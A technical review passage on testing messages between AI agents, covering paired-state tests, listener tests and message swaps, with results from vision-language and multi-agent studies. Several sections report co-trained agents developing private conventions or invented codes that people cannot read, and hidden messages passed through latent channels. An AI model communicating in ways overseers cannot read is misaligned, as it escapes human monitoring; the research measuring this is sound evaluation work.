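A language model can write a different message each time it gets the same input, so a changed claim may be due to chance. The evaluator should generate several messages for each state. If A names the hall in 1 of 10 runs before the key moves and in 7 of 10 afterwards, the rate rose by 60 percentage points. Comparing two batches of messages from the unchanged state shows how large a difference can arise by chance. Turning off random sampling reduces the variation, but then the test covers only one of the messages A might have sent.

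Repeating runs on the same episode does not replace testing more episodes, because ten messages about one kitchen reveal little about other houses. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) repeated each experiment five times, and mean accuracy varied by less than one percentage point. When results are that stable, money is better spent on new scenes than on more repeats.

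Altering the state can also produce one that would never occur, such as a key floating in mid-air. If this confuses the agent, its message is weak evidence about its normal messages. In a simulator, the evaluator can avoid such states by making only changes that a robot could have made.

Edited photographs are harder to control because a model might react to traces of the editing instead of the altered fact. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) deals with this by passing unaltered images through the same image generator, so that altered and unaltered images share its style.

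Edits also fail, often because the image generator defaults to the typical version of an object. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. Someone therefore has to check each picture. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses a judge to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a model's answer and explanation fit the edited image. It instructs the judge to work out the new scene from the editing instructions, so if an edit fails, the judge could give an accurate answer a low rating.

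### When models describe what they expect to see

Tests with paired images have exposed a large weakness in vision-language models, which many robots would use to see. The clearest evidence comes from *CounterCount*, by Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026). They generated pictures of familiar things, then edited one countable feature in each, for example giving a rabbit four ears. After people checked every image, 554 pairs remained. For each image, models had to say how many of the feature there were, choosing from four options.

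Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Although people saw each image for only a few seconds, their majority answers were right for 98.9% of ordinary images and 97.5% of altered ones, so the altered images were not inherently difficult. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones, below two open models. Accuracy on ordinary images was therefore a poor indicator of whether a model was counting.

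The errors support this explanation better than the drop in accuracy does, because some altered images had more to count and may have been harder for that reason. On altered images, models gave the usual number in 39.1% of answers and some other wrong number in 11.4%, so 77% of their errors were the usual number. If errors were spread evenly over three wrong options, that share would be about a third.

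Models wrongly gave the usual number for 64–67% of images with something missing, compared with 22–36% of images with something added. If the same holds for rooms, a robot is more likely to report that a missing key is still on its usual hook than to overlook an extra key.

Warning the models that some images were altered raised their average to only 53.8%. Blurring everything except the counted parts helped by a similar amount, which suggests that recognising the animal or object prompts the usual answer. The main tests ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, but turning it on for four models added only 3.8 points.

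Earlier models did worse on a different set of images. Vo and colleagues tested five, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The models scored 100% on unmodified images and 17.05% on altered ones, where 75.7% of their answers were the ones expected for the unmodified images. Yet a simple classifier could count animals' legs with 95.26% accuracy from the internal signals of models' image-processing components. The information was present in the model but missing from its answer, so an unchanged message does not prove that the agent couldn't see the difference.

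*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers into correct, expectation-following and other. The same division would work equally well for the robots. After the key moves to the hall, "hall" is correct, "kitchen" follows expectation, and "bathroom" suggests some other problem. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on original images to 46.7% on altered ones, where 51.3% of its answers followed expectation. The prompts stated the usual fact before the question, which probably made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary use.

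The problem also appears in unedited photographs, so editing isn't the whole explanation. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) kept 50 photographs the same and changed only which object they asked about. Four models had F1 scores between 96 and 100 when the objects suited the scene, but about 60 when they did not. GPT-5 missed a train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field that had none.

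The problem also occurs without images. In *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), language models planned household tasks from a written list of the objects in a scene. The experimenters deleted an object that the task needed and left the instruction unchanged. With Llama-3.3-70B, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the scene rose from 1.5% to 22.8%. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it rose only from zero to 2.2%. Both models are now old, and their outputs were goals, not reports, but a robot that plans to use a missing washing machine may well tell its partner that there is one.

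The most extreme paired test removes the evidence entirely. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that models given no image will still describe one, and that these descriptions don't differ noticeably from descriptions of real images.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compares a blank image with a genuine image of the right kind that is the wrong one. Before extra training, models answered as if they had seen the evidence in 45.0% to 88.2% of these cases, depending on the model. Training reduced the range to 2.9–18.1%, and all the remaining failures came from genuine but wrong images. A test that only blanks out A's camera would miss these failures, so giving A a picture of a different kitchen is a better check. Training also made the models sometimes decline to answer when the image was the right one.

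## Testing whether a listener can find what the message refers to

A message can change correctly whenever the state changes and still not identify what it refers to. If the kitchen contains two red keys, "There is a red key in the kitchen" is true, but B can't tell which one A means. A listener test measures whether a message is specific enough for a listener, either a person or a model, to pick out what the sender meant from several candidates. The other candidates are called distractors.

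Suppose the evaluator puts four keys in the kitchen: a red one and a blue one on the table, and a red one and a blue one on the shelf. The test then goes as follows:

1. Mark one key as the target in A's view, for example the red key on the table.
2. Have A write a message that identifies it.
3. Give the listener the message and a view of all four keys, without the mark.
4. Record which key the listener picks.
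5. Repeat with other targets and layouts, and compare the share of correct picks with chance, here 25%.

If a message is true of n candidates, including the target, a listener who takes it literally must guess among them and is right 1/n of the time. If there are two red keys and only the target is on the table, "the red key" scores 1/2 on average and "the red key on the table" scores 1.

The message must not identify the target except by describing it. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) adapted a human game in which one player describes one of 20 tangram pieces (abstract shapes that are hard to name) and the other finds it. Models can't click on a picture, so each piece had a two-letter tag for the listener to report. When a round was difficult, GPT-4o often put the target's tag in its message, which made the description unnecessary. The researchers used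 GPT-5 instead and ended any session in which a message revealed a tag.

### Choosing the distractors

Adding distractors lowers the chance level, so raw scores from tests with different numbers of candidates are not comparable. *TRACE* (2026) cites 77% accuracy for people who chose after reading only the first message in a game with twelve tangrams, where chance is 8.33%. The formula used earlier to correct for the shuffled baseline also works here, with chance as the baseline. It converts 77% to 0.75 with twelve candidates, but to 0.54 with two.

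The similarity of the distractors can matter more than their number. If the other three objects in the kitchen were a spoon, a cup and a plate, "the key" would be enough. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that agents can use coarse messages when the distractors are random, but have to mention a detail when the distractors differ from the target only in that detail. An evaluator should therefore choose distractors that the receiver could plausibly confuse with the target during the real task.

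Software can help find hard test cases. *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language* (Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou, 2021) used a language model to choose distractors whose meaning was close to the target's in a game about sentences. *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication* (Tang, Mao and Suhr, 2024) trained a program to arrange objects so that a pair of GPT-4o agents would fail. Its arrangements lowered that pair's success rate from 61.1% to 57.2% and human pairs' from 90.2% to 84.9%.

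### A code that only its own listener understood

The choice of listener can change the result even more. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) used a version of the two-picture game described earlier, in which the listener has to identify the sender's target. The pictures were synthetic and often included two children called Mike and Jenny. The results below come from 1,000 pairs of similar pictures.

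The researchers first tested people, using captions other people had already written for the pictures. When the sender picked a caption of the target at random, without seeing the distractor, listeners were right 81% of the time. When the sender saw both pictures and chose the caption that best told them apart, listeners were right 97% of the time. Each figure comes from only 50 rounds, but the gap is large. An accurate caption was not always enough for the listener to identify the target, because the sender also needed to know what the listener might confuse with it.

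They then trained several artificial senders. One started without any language and invented its own code. The others started from a captioning model that had learned from human captions to describe one picture at a time. They tested the senders with three kinds of listener: a model trained together with the sender, a fixed model trained beforehand on distinctive human captions, and people.

| Sender | Listener trained with it | Fixed listener | People |
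|---|---|---|---|
| Invented code | 0.98 | – | 0.50 |
| Captioning model, not trained for the game | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Captioning model, then retrained for success in the game | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Captioning model trained on captions and the game together | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Unchanged captioning model, with a second component trained to choose among 20 of its captions | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

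The listener that had learned the invented code identified what its messages referred to almost perfectly, and people did no better than chance. That is unsurprising for meaningless symbols, but senders that wrote English had the same problem. One scored 0.94 and another 0.83 with the listeners trained with them, yet with people the first scored 15 percentage points lower than the second.

The fixed listener ranked the four English-writing senders in the same order as people did, which makes it a useful substitute when human listeners are too expensive. It became less reliable once the researchers used it for training. Retraining the sender from the fourth row against the fixed listener raised its score with that listener from 0.71 to 0.80 but lowered its score with people from 0.71 to 0.68. An evaluator should therefore test with a listener that was not used to train the sender.

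### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured how far training for task success can move agents away from ordinary English. One agent translated French picture captions into English, and a second translated that English into German. The reward depended only on the German. Training both agents raised the German score from 16.30 to 24.51 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, but lowered the English score from 27.18 to 12.38. Training only the second agent left the English unchanged and still raised the German score to 22.37, so most of the improvement didn't require drift.

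Lee and colleagues illustrate why rewarding messages for sounding like English isn't enough. An agent that wants to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" might write "floopy globber" if nothing constrains it. If it is rewarded only for sounding like English, it might write "democracy is a political system", which is good English but unrelated to the animals. Rewarding plausible English raised the English score to 21.63, and also rewarding messages that matched the picture raised it to 23.65.

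Lazaridou and colleagues separate these two problems and add a third:

| Type of drift | What goes wrong | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | The message is no longer fluent, grammatical English | "it is camping camping" | Probability of the message according to an ordinary language model |
| Semantic | Words no longer match what they describe | "the tent is in the tree", with "tree" used for the ground | Probability according to a model that also sees the target picture; word overlap with human captions |
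| Pragmatic | The listener understands something that a person would not | "Mike has a hat", when he has one in both pictures | Success of the listener trained with the sender, minus success of people |

The measure of structural drift easily detects severe cases. The captioning model's messages had an average log probability of −8.63, where numbers closer to zero mean more natural text, while those of the model retrained for the game averaged −442.00. (Long repetitive messages probably contribute to this, because each extra word lowers the total.)

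The measures of semantic drift are less sensitive. The sender that sometimes wrote "tree" for the ground had an average score of −8.79 from the model that saw the picture, compared with −7.72 for the captioning model. Its word overlap with human captions was 0.71, compared with 0.73. Occasional wrong words barely affect such averages, but checking each claim against the state would catch them.

### When every message is a true human caption

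The measure of pragmatic drift also responds to the other two kinds, because people can fail to find the target picture when a message is ungrammatical or false. To isolate pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues had the sender choose among captions that people had written for the target picture instead of writing its own, so every message was fluent and true. They then varied how much of the two agents could change during training.

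| What training could change | Listener trained with the sender | People |
|---|---|---|
| How the sender chose a caption | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| That, and how the sender processed pictures | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| That, and how the listener processed pictures | 0.96 | 0.88 |

As the agents were given more freedom to adapt to each other, they did better together, but people did worse with the same sender. In one case, the sender chose "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. A person could only guess which picture was meant, but the trained listener picked correctly. The two agents must have come to use the caption to convey more than its ordinary meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker.

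This sender would have a grounding accuracy of 100% if each claim in its messages were checked against the target picture, and it would score 96% with the co-trained listener. Neither score would show that its messages were often less useful to people than other true captions would have been, but comparing the co-trained listener's accuracy with a literal listener's would. For example, "Mike has a hat" is true of both pictures, so a literal listener would choose correctly half the time. A listener that does consistently better on such messages is using other information.

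Pairing senders with listeners they did not train with is another way to detect private conventions. Gupta and colleagues trained five sets of agents separately and tested every sender with every listener. With their own training method, success barely fell when the sender and listener came from different sets, but with an earlier method, agents did best with the partners they had trained with. In the tests with people, participants did not know which agent they were playing with and never played consecutive games with the same one. Otherwise, a participant could have learned an agent's habits, such as always calling cats "onions".

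Language models that have not trained together seem less likely to develop private conventions during a conversation. Wang and colleagues compared the wording of partners with the wording of two players from different pairs who had described the same piece at a similar point in the game. Among people, partners' wording was more similar than that of players from different pairs, which indicates that partners had agreed on names for the pieces. GPT-5 agents used almost the same wording whether or not they had played together. The agents succeeded in 95.03% of rounds and used about 129 words per round, while people succeeded in 99.79% and used about 21.

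However, all the agents in that comparison were copies of the same model. If every copy of GPT-5 uses a word in the same unusual way, a listener that has never interacted with the speaker will use it that way too. Only testing with a different model or a person as the listener can reveal such conventions.

### The same messages with different listeners

A listener that never trained with the sender can still give misleading scores. Tang and colleagues placed a speaker and a listener at different positions in a realistic 3D room containing three identical balls. The speaker saw the target ball in blue and had to describe where it was, while the listener saw all three in red. People wrote 2,970 descriptions. For each one, three other people tried to pick out the target, and the researchers took the majority choice as the answer.

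Human pairs succeeded 87.6% of the time. When models read the same human descriptions, the best model, Ferret, picked the right ball 69.2% of the time, and the worst, ViperGPT, about 57%. An evaluator who used only ViperGPT as the listener would have concluded that people write poor descriptions.

Weak listeners can also hide differences between senders. In rooms with randomly placed balls, people found the right referent for 90.2% of human descriptions and 67.8% of GPT-4o's. The model Groma found it for 64.3% of the human descriptions and 66.5% of GPT-4o's, which wrongly ranks GPT-4o above the human senders.

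Using human-written messages as a benchmark does not fully solve this. For each listener, the evaluator can calculate

relative score = (success with the agent's messages − chance) ÷ (success with human messages − chance).

With human listeners, GPT-4o's relative score is (64.9 − 33.3) ÷ (87.6 − 33.3) = 0.58. With Ferret, it is (65.0 − 33.3) ÷ (69.2 − 33.3) = 0.88. Ferret probably missed much of what made the human descriptions better, so GPT-4o's descriptions looked nearly as good. These models are old, but the same comparison is worth running for any model listener.

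The rule for combining several listeners' answers also affects the score. If three listeners are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority answer is right about 90% of the time. In practice, a vague message tends to mislead all three, so the gain is smaller. The evaluator should report whether a score is based on individual answers or majority answers.

In this test, the speaker's and listener's different positions can affect whether a message is true as well as whether the listener finds the target. "The ball on the left" can be true from the speaker's position and false from the listener's. Tang and colleagues found that models described the target's location from the listener's point of view much less often than people did. The record for the two robots should therefore include which way each was facing, and the extractor should note whose left a claim refers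 to.

### Copied answers in a picture-matching game

Recent tests let two models talk back and forth, which is closer to how agents work but makes it harder to tell what a score measures. In Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025), *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, each player has three photographs and must work out which ones the partner also has. Three models each played 50 three-round games with copies of themselves. Each of the two players labels three photographs per round, so the maximum score per game is 18, and random guessing would earn 9 on average.

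| Players | Score out of 18 | Score corrected for chance | Words per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.62 | 0.85 | 338 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.02 | 0.67 | 800 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.52 | 0.50 | 428 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.62 | 0.40 | 806 |

Some of the models' success came from copying answers that their partners revealed. Copying works when the correct labels are the same for both players, as they were in 56 of 150 rounds. GPT-4.1 scored 1.10 points more out of 6 in those rounds than in the others, while the difference for people was under 0.1. When the prompt told GPT-4.1 not to reveal its guesses, its difference shrank to 0.26. An evaluator can prevent copying from helping by ensuring that the sender's answer is never the correct answer for the listener.

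Imai and colleagues also tested whether an automatic text-image similarity score could replace the game. It could not, because the score showed no relationship with task success. People had the lowest similarity scores and the highest task scores, probably because they stopped repeating details once they understood each other.

### Why pairs fail

*PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) used four tasks to study what goes wrong in conversations between agents. Two GPT-4o agents held 100 conversations per task, each limited to 30 turns. In the task closest to a listener test, one agent sees a sequence of four tangrams and the other has to reproduce it from a set of eight. Only 34% of pairs succeeded, even though they could try again after a wrong answer. Success was 55% when one agent guided the other through a map, 73% when they completed a grid together and 80% when they looked for differences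 between two scenes.

GPT-4o then listed the errors in each conversation, and a program grouped the 1,621 errors into six types:

| Type of failure | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 34.7% | Declaring that two grids match when a tool reports a difference |
| Using feedback | 21.2% | Resubmitting a sequence that was already rejected |
| Unclear communication | 17.4% | Describing missing objects as "some items near the towel" |
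| Tracking progress | 15.1% | Directing the partner into another blocked move |
| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% | Planning a route through a visible obstacle |
| Reading images | 5.6% | Reporting the wrong symbols in a grid |

Hernandez and Wilson call the third type "grounding", meaning reaching a shared understanding in conversation. It is the only type defined by how well the agents communicate. Many of the other errors could make a pair fail even if the first description was accurate and clear. Failure to use feedback appeared in 78.5% of unsuccessful conversations and 21.5% of successful ones, the largest difference of any type. Verification errors were more common in successful conversations, perhaps because those pairs checked their work more often. These percentages are rough because GPT-4o was judging conversations between copies of itself.

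Adding instructions that addressed all six types raised overall success from 60.5% to 70.5%. For example, the instructions told agents to describe things by several distinguishing features and never to resubmit a rejected answer. Because the instructions changed both the messages and how agents responded to them, the improvement does not show that the messages became clearer.

### When several senders share one listener

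*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tested a listener that depended on several senders. Three "directors" each saw one side of a target structure made of coloured blocks, and a "builder" had to reconstruct it from their messages. The study compared 15 models as directors and always used GPT-4o-mini as the builder, which makes it easier to attribute differences in the results to the directors.

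A language model judge found that directors running on the seven proprietary models reasoned better about the missing blocks and wrote better individual messages than those running on the eight open models. But their teams averaged less progress, 0.387 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.525 for the open models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.285, while the much smaller Mistral-7B reached 0.631. The most common failed moves put a block on the wrong layer. Others put it in the wrong place or did not specify both cells that a large block covers.

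Weaker teams also removed blocks too often. Nath and colleagues suggest that directors who made good use of their own view noticed more apparent errors and asked for more corrections, which used up the 20 turns. Individual messages scored almost the same for quality whether or not the builder then made a correct move. But a separate score for whether the directors' messages together were enough to identify a correct move was much lower when the builder did not make one. The robots' messages could have the same problem if A and a third robot gave B instructions that were each sensible but incompatible.

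The design makes the ranking of models less certain. To reduce the effect of the builder's own reasoning, the researchers listed up to five moves for it each turn that would bring the structure closer to the target. A builder that ignored the directors and picked from this list would still make progress, so vague messages may have hurt progress less than specific requests to remove blocks. Running the game with silent directors would show how much progress comes from the list alone. GPT-4o-mini also judged the messages, and it may have shared the builder's misunderstandings.

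### Successful messages with false claims

A listener can find the right object from a message that is partly false. Suppose A writes "The red key on the table, next to the vase", but there is no vase. If only one red key is on the table, the listener will still pick it. The message passes the listener test even though one of its two claims about the key's position is false, which could matter later if B looks for the vase.

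Longer messages are more likely to contain an error and still lead the listener to the right object, because they include more details that could identify it and more that could be wrong. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained models to describe objects in photographs. One training method produced descriptions that averaged 4.0 words, and people identified the right object from them 80.0% of the time. Other methods achieved success rates as high as 86%, but their descriptions averaged up to 24.4 words. Evaluations should therefore report message length and grounding accuracy alongside listener scores.

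A listener can also fail the test when the message is good. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) gave vision-language models transcripts of people describing cards to each other and asked them to match the cards as the human listener had. The models did poorly. Before blaming the speaker for a wrong choice, the evaluator can give the same message to a second listener and check whether it is true of the target and of nothing else in view. If the message fits only the target, the first listener made the mistake.

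## Swapping messages to see what the receiver does with them

In a listener test, the listener has only the message. In a real task, B also has its own camera, its memory and a usual order for searching rooms, so it might find the red key without using A's message. An evaluator can check whether B uses the message by replaying the same moment with a different one and comparing what B does. Unlike a paired-state test, which changes the house and checks A's message, a message swap changes only what B reads.

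### Positive signaling and positive listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, by Lowe and colleagues, divides communication into positive signaling and positive listening. An agent shows positive signaling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if at least one message from another agent makes it behave differently than it would with no message. If agent A usually writes "The red key is in the kitchen" after seeing the key there, A is signaling, but agent B is listening only if the sentence changes what B does.

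When the paper appeared in 2019, most measures of communication covered only signaling. One of them, speaker consistency, is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. The formula is the earlier one for messages and states, with actions in place of states. A gets a high score if it writes "I'm going to the study" before going to the study and "I'm going to the hall" before going to the hall. The score would be just as high if B never received either message.

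Pairing A's message with B's action instead gives a measure called instantaneous coordination. It measures listening, but it averages over all episodes, so it misses responses that depend on the situation. Lowe and colleagues give the example of a game with two actions and random payoffs, in which one player always announces its move truthfully and the other picks the best reply. Whichever move the first player announces, each action is the best reply about half the time, so on average the messages and replies look unrelated and the measure is zero, even though the second player uses every message.

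Their own measure, the causal influence of communication, keeps the situation fixed and varies only the message. For a situation s,

influence(s) = Σ p(m | s) p(a | s, m) log [p(a | s, m) ÷ p(a | s)],

where p(m | s) is the probability that the sender sends m, p(a | s, m) is the probability that the receiver takes action a after reading m, and p(a | s) is the average of that probability over the sender's possible messages. The sum runs over every message and action, and the evaluator averages the result over many situations. If B would go to the hall no matter what A wrote, the two probabilities in the brackets are equal and the influence is zero.

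### Agents that signaled without listening

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to play simple games. Each player picked an action, and a payoff table determined both players' rewards. The payoffs changed every round, and both players could see the whole table. Before acting, each player sent the other a single symbol.

In games with two actions per player, the symbols predicted the senders' own moves, and one agent seemed to announce clearly what it would do next. The researchers then trained new agents while replacing every symbol with a random one before delivery. Speaker consistency, which measures how well symbols predict the sender's own moves, hardly changed, even though no message could affect another agent during training.

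| Training setup | Speaker consistency |
|---|---|
| Working channel | 0.202 |
| Messages scrambled before delivery | 0.198 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 |

The last two rows show that the apparent announcements were a by-product of how the agents chose their actions. In the standard setup, one network produced both the message and the action. To choose actions well, the network had to separate situations that called for different actions in its last shared layer. The message output used the same layer, so its symbols tended to differ between those situations too, even when that output was untrained. With separate networks, most of the relationship between messages and actions disappeared.

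Causal influence correctly showed that messages had little effect on the receiver in most games. It was within 2% of its lowest possible value in 89.3% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games. The published minimum for two actions is 1.386, the natural logarithm of the number of available symbols, although the formula above would give zero. The average was 0.022 above that published minimum. The agents had little reason to listen, because both could see the payoffs. A classifier trained to predict the opponent's move did about as well without the message as with it.

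A language model produces its messages and its actions with the same network. Agent A's message "I'll search the bathroom next" may therefore reliably predict what A will do and still have no effect on agent B.

### How to run a message swap

Lowe and colleagues could try every symbol. Agents that write English can send any number of different messages, so the evaluator has to choose a few replacements that isolate specific effects. Suppose A has seen the red key in the kitchen, and B is about to choose a room. The test then goes as follows:

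1. Save the episode just before B reads A's message, including B's observations, memory, instructions and earlier messages.
2. Deliver A's original message and record where B goes.
3. Restore the saved episode, deliver one of the replacements below, and record B's choice again.
4. Repeat for each replacement, keeping the sender's name, the format and the approximate length the same.
5. Run every version several times, as in a paired-state test.

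| What B receives | Example | Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | "The red key is in the kitchen. The bathroom is empty." | – | – |
| No message | – | Original against none | The overall effect of the message |
| Irrelevant message | "Squares have four sides. Grass is green." | Irrelevant against none | The effect of receiving any text |
| Message from another episode | "I found the red key in the study. Nothing in the hall." | Original against other episode | The value of content about this episode |
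| One fact altered | "The red key is in the study. The bathroom is empty." | Altered against original | Whether B follows that particular fact |

The message from another episode should come from the same house and the same kind of task, or B may dismiss it because it mentions a room that doesn't exist. It should also name the wrong room. If the key is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, a randomly chosen message will be right a quarter of the time, which makes the content look less useful than it is.

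B must also have no other access to the original content. If B can still read in an earlier message or a shared log that the key is in the kitchen, the swap will seem to have little effect.

Two checks can show whether the test itself works. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2027) replace the swapped message with the original and require the measured effect to be exactly zero. With random sampling, the effect will only be close to zero. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) replays 959 saved handoffs from a coordinating agent to the agent that acts. In one version, the message arrives only after the receiver has committed to its action, so any effect on that action would reveal a mistake in the setup.

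### A worked example

Suppose the evaluator runs 100 episodes in which the red key is equally likely to be in any of four rooms. A knows where it is, B doesn't, and B can search only one room. The swapped messages always name a wrong room.

| Message B receives | Goes to the right room | Goes to the room in the message |
|---|---|---|
| A's true message | 90 | 90 |
| None | 25 | – |
| Message from another episode | 5 | 85 |

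Without a message, B does no better than guessing. The overall effect of A's message is 90 − 25 = 65 percentage points, but the effect of its content is 90 − 5 = 85 points. The two differ because a wrong message is worse for B than silence, by 25 − 5 = 20 points:

(original − none) = (other episode − none) + (original − other episode)

65 = −20 + 85.

B follows the swapped message in 85% of episodes but would go to the named room by chance in about 25%. The usual correction for chance gives (85 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25) = 0.80. If B goes to whichever room the message names 85% of the time and to each of the others 5% of the time, the causal influence is 1.15 bits out of a possible 2.

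If B went to the right room 90 times even with the swapped message, it must have had another way of finding the key. If it did so 60 times with either the original or the swapped message and 25 times with no message, B would be benefiting from receiving a message but not from its content, perhaps because any message prompts B to look around before choosing.

Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, found a similar pattern in agents that exchange numerical vectors instead of text. An evaluator can use the same test design to swap sentences. They split a chain of lookup facts between two agents, so that the receiver could not work out the answer alone. The receiver was right 72.9% of the time with the correct message, 8.6% with no message and 9.3% with a message from another example. When they altered a single fact on the sender's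 side, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer implied by the new fact in 72.9%. The last figure is the strongest evidence that the receiver uses the message's content, because a message that only confused it would not lead it to one particular wrong answer.

A swap can reveal this kind of dependence only if the receiver needs what the sender knows. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, using agents that pass on their stored internal states. When the receiver needed the sender's private information, its accuracy was 100% with the right message and 23–25% with messages irrelevant to the answer. When the receiver didn't need it, replacing the right message changed the results by at most 2.8 points. An evaluator should therefore report separately on episodes in which B has already seen the key, because a small effect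 there doesn't mean B ignores messages in general.

### Why deleting the message is a poor control

Deleting a message removes its information, but it also changes the form of the receiver's input. Lowe and colleagues warn that a neural network may fail on input unlike its training data, so blanking out messages can lower performance even if they contained nothing useful. They recommend training a separate set of agents without the channel. That is rarely practical for large language models, so researchers have to replace messages instead of deleting them.

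Zhang and Emu measured how much the choice of control matters. Their agents also passed on internal states, this time while answering maths and science questions. For each question, the receiver got no message, one about another question in the same test, one it had generated itself, or the sender's real message. The differences in accuracy on two maths tests, in percentage points, were:

| Model and test | Real against none | Other question's against none | Real against other question's |
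|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, receiving a message of this kind hurt the smaller model, but the message's content helped by nearly as much, so a test that only deleted messages would show almost no difference. In the third row, a message about a different problem gave more than half of the 15-point gain. The samples were small, from 40 to 100 questions, and the content effect in the last row could be zero.

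Replacing the sender's message with one the receiver writes itself tests whether a second agent is needed. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 2.00 points lower with the sender's message than with its own, produced with the same amount of computation, although that difference could also be due to chance. In the robot example, B would write itself a note before choosing a room. If the note helps as much as A's message, B mostly benefited from the extra thinking.

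Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small language models play repeated two-player games with two actions, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Before each round, players could exchange non-binding one-sentence messages, which economists call cheap talk. Across all models and games, messages reduced how often players switched actions between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%.

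To find out why, they took 38,400 decisions from these games and replayed each with seven versions of the current message, keeping the history fixed. For each version, they calculated the chance that two successive choices would differ. If p is the probability of the first action in one round and q is its probability in the next, that chance is

expected switching = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

Three of the versions give the clearest comparison. The figures are percentage-point reductions in expected switching relative to no message, so a negative number means more switching.

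| Current text | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.94 | 4.40 | −0.43 | −0.75 |
| Irrelevant text, labelled as unrelated | 7.39 | 4.82 | −0.63 | 2.42 |
| Same irrelevant text, labelled as the partner's message | −8.19 | −0.52 | −6.38 | −10.92 |

The irrelevant text consisted of statements such as "The sky is blue". It reduced switching in Falcon about as much as a real message did. Attributing the same text to the partner increased switching in every model. The effect of a real message on Qwen is therefore about 13 points compared with silence and 21 points compared with irrelevant text from the partner.

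Neither comparison is clearly right, since a partner suddenly writing about the sky may itself disrupt the receiver's behavior. For the robots, a plausible message with no useful content, such as "I'm still looking around", is probably a better control than a list of truisms. An evaluator can also report results for several controls, as Lorè and colleagues do.

Replaying one message at a time can miss influence that builds up over several messages. In complete games, communication reduced Granite's switching by 73.5 points, yet its partner's latest message had almost no effect in the replay. Earlier messages, and the moves they led to, had presumably already shaped Granite's behaviour, so it is worth letting some episodes continue after the swap as well as recording B's next action.

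In another replay, Lorè and colleagues compared a selfish message with a cooperative one after different moves by the partner. For Gemma, the selfish message raised expected switching by 11.90 points after one move and lowered it by 24.32 points after the other. Here too, an average over both situations would make the message look much less influential than it was.

### Keeping the sender's label fixed

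Swapping a message can accidentally change who appears to have written it. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) showed models their own earlier opinion alongside those of other agents, and swapped the text labelled as the model's own with that of an agent that disagreed. The wording stayed the same, but the models' preference between the two answers shifted by 0.75 to 1.30 logits, which multiplies the odds by about 2 to 3.7. If a replay puts A's message into B's memory as though B had written it, the result will partly measure how much B trusts its own messages.

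Different labels for someone else's text may matter less. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave receivers the same wrong message but varied how they described its source. GPT-4o-mini abandoned a correct answer in 17 of 64 cases when the message came from "a teammate", 16 when it came from an unverified tool and 18 when it had no source. Adding an instruction to put the evidence first left the number at 16. With no message, GPT-4o-mini abandoned a correct answer in only one of the 64 cases.

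### Wrong messages that override good evidence

In the worked example, B had no evidence, so following a wrong message was a reasonable mistake. Gong and colleagues tested receivers that had enough evidence to answer correctly. One model drafted an answer, then the receiver read the draft together with the evidence and gave the final answer. The study covered five receivers and five benchmarks, four about answering questions from text and one about writing database queries.

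The researchers first ran each receiver three times with the evidence but no draft. They counted a task as solvable if at least two of the three answers were correct, which gave 2,667 solvable cases. After seeing the draft, the receivers got 297 of these (11.1%) wrong. The highest error rate for any one model and benchmark was 32%, for Kimi K2.6 writing database queries.

The 11.1% understates the effect of a wrong message, because many of the drafts were correct. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, GPT-4o-mini lost 13.2% of all its solvable questions. In the label test, which used only solvable questions with wrong drafts, it lost 26.6%.

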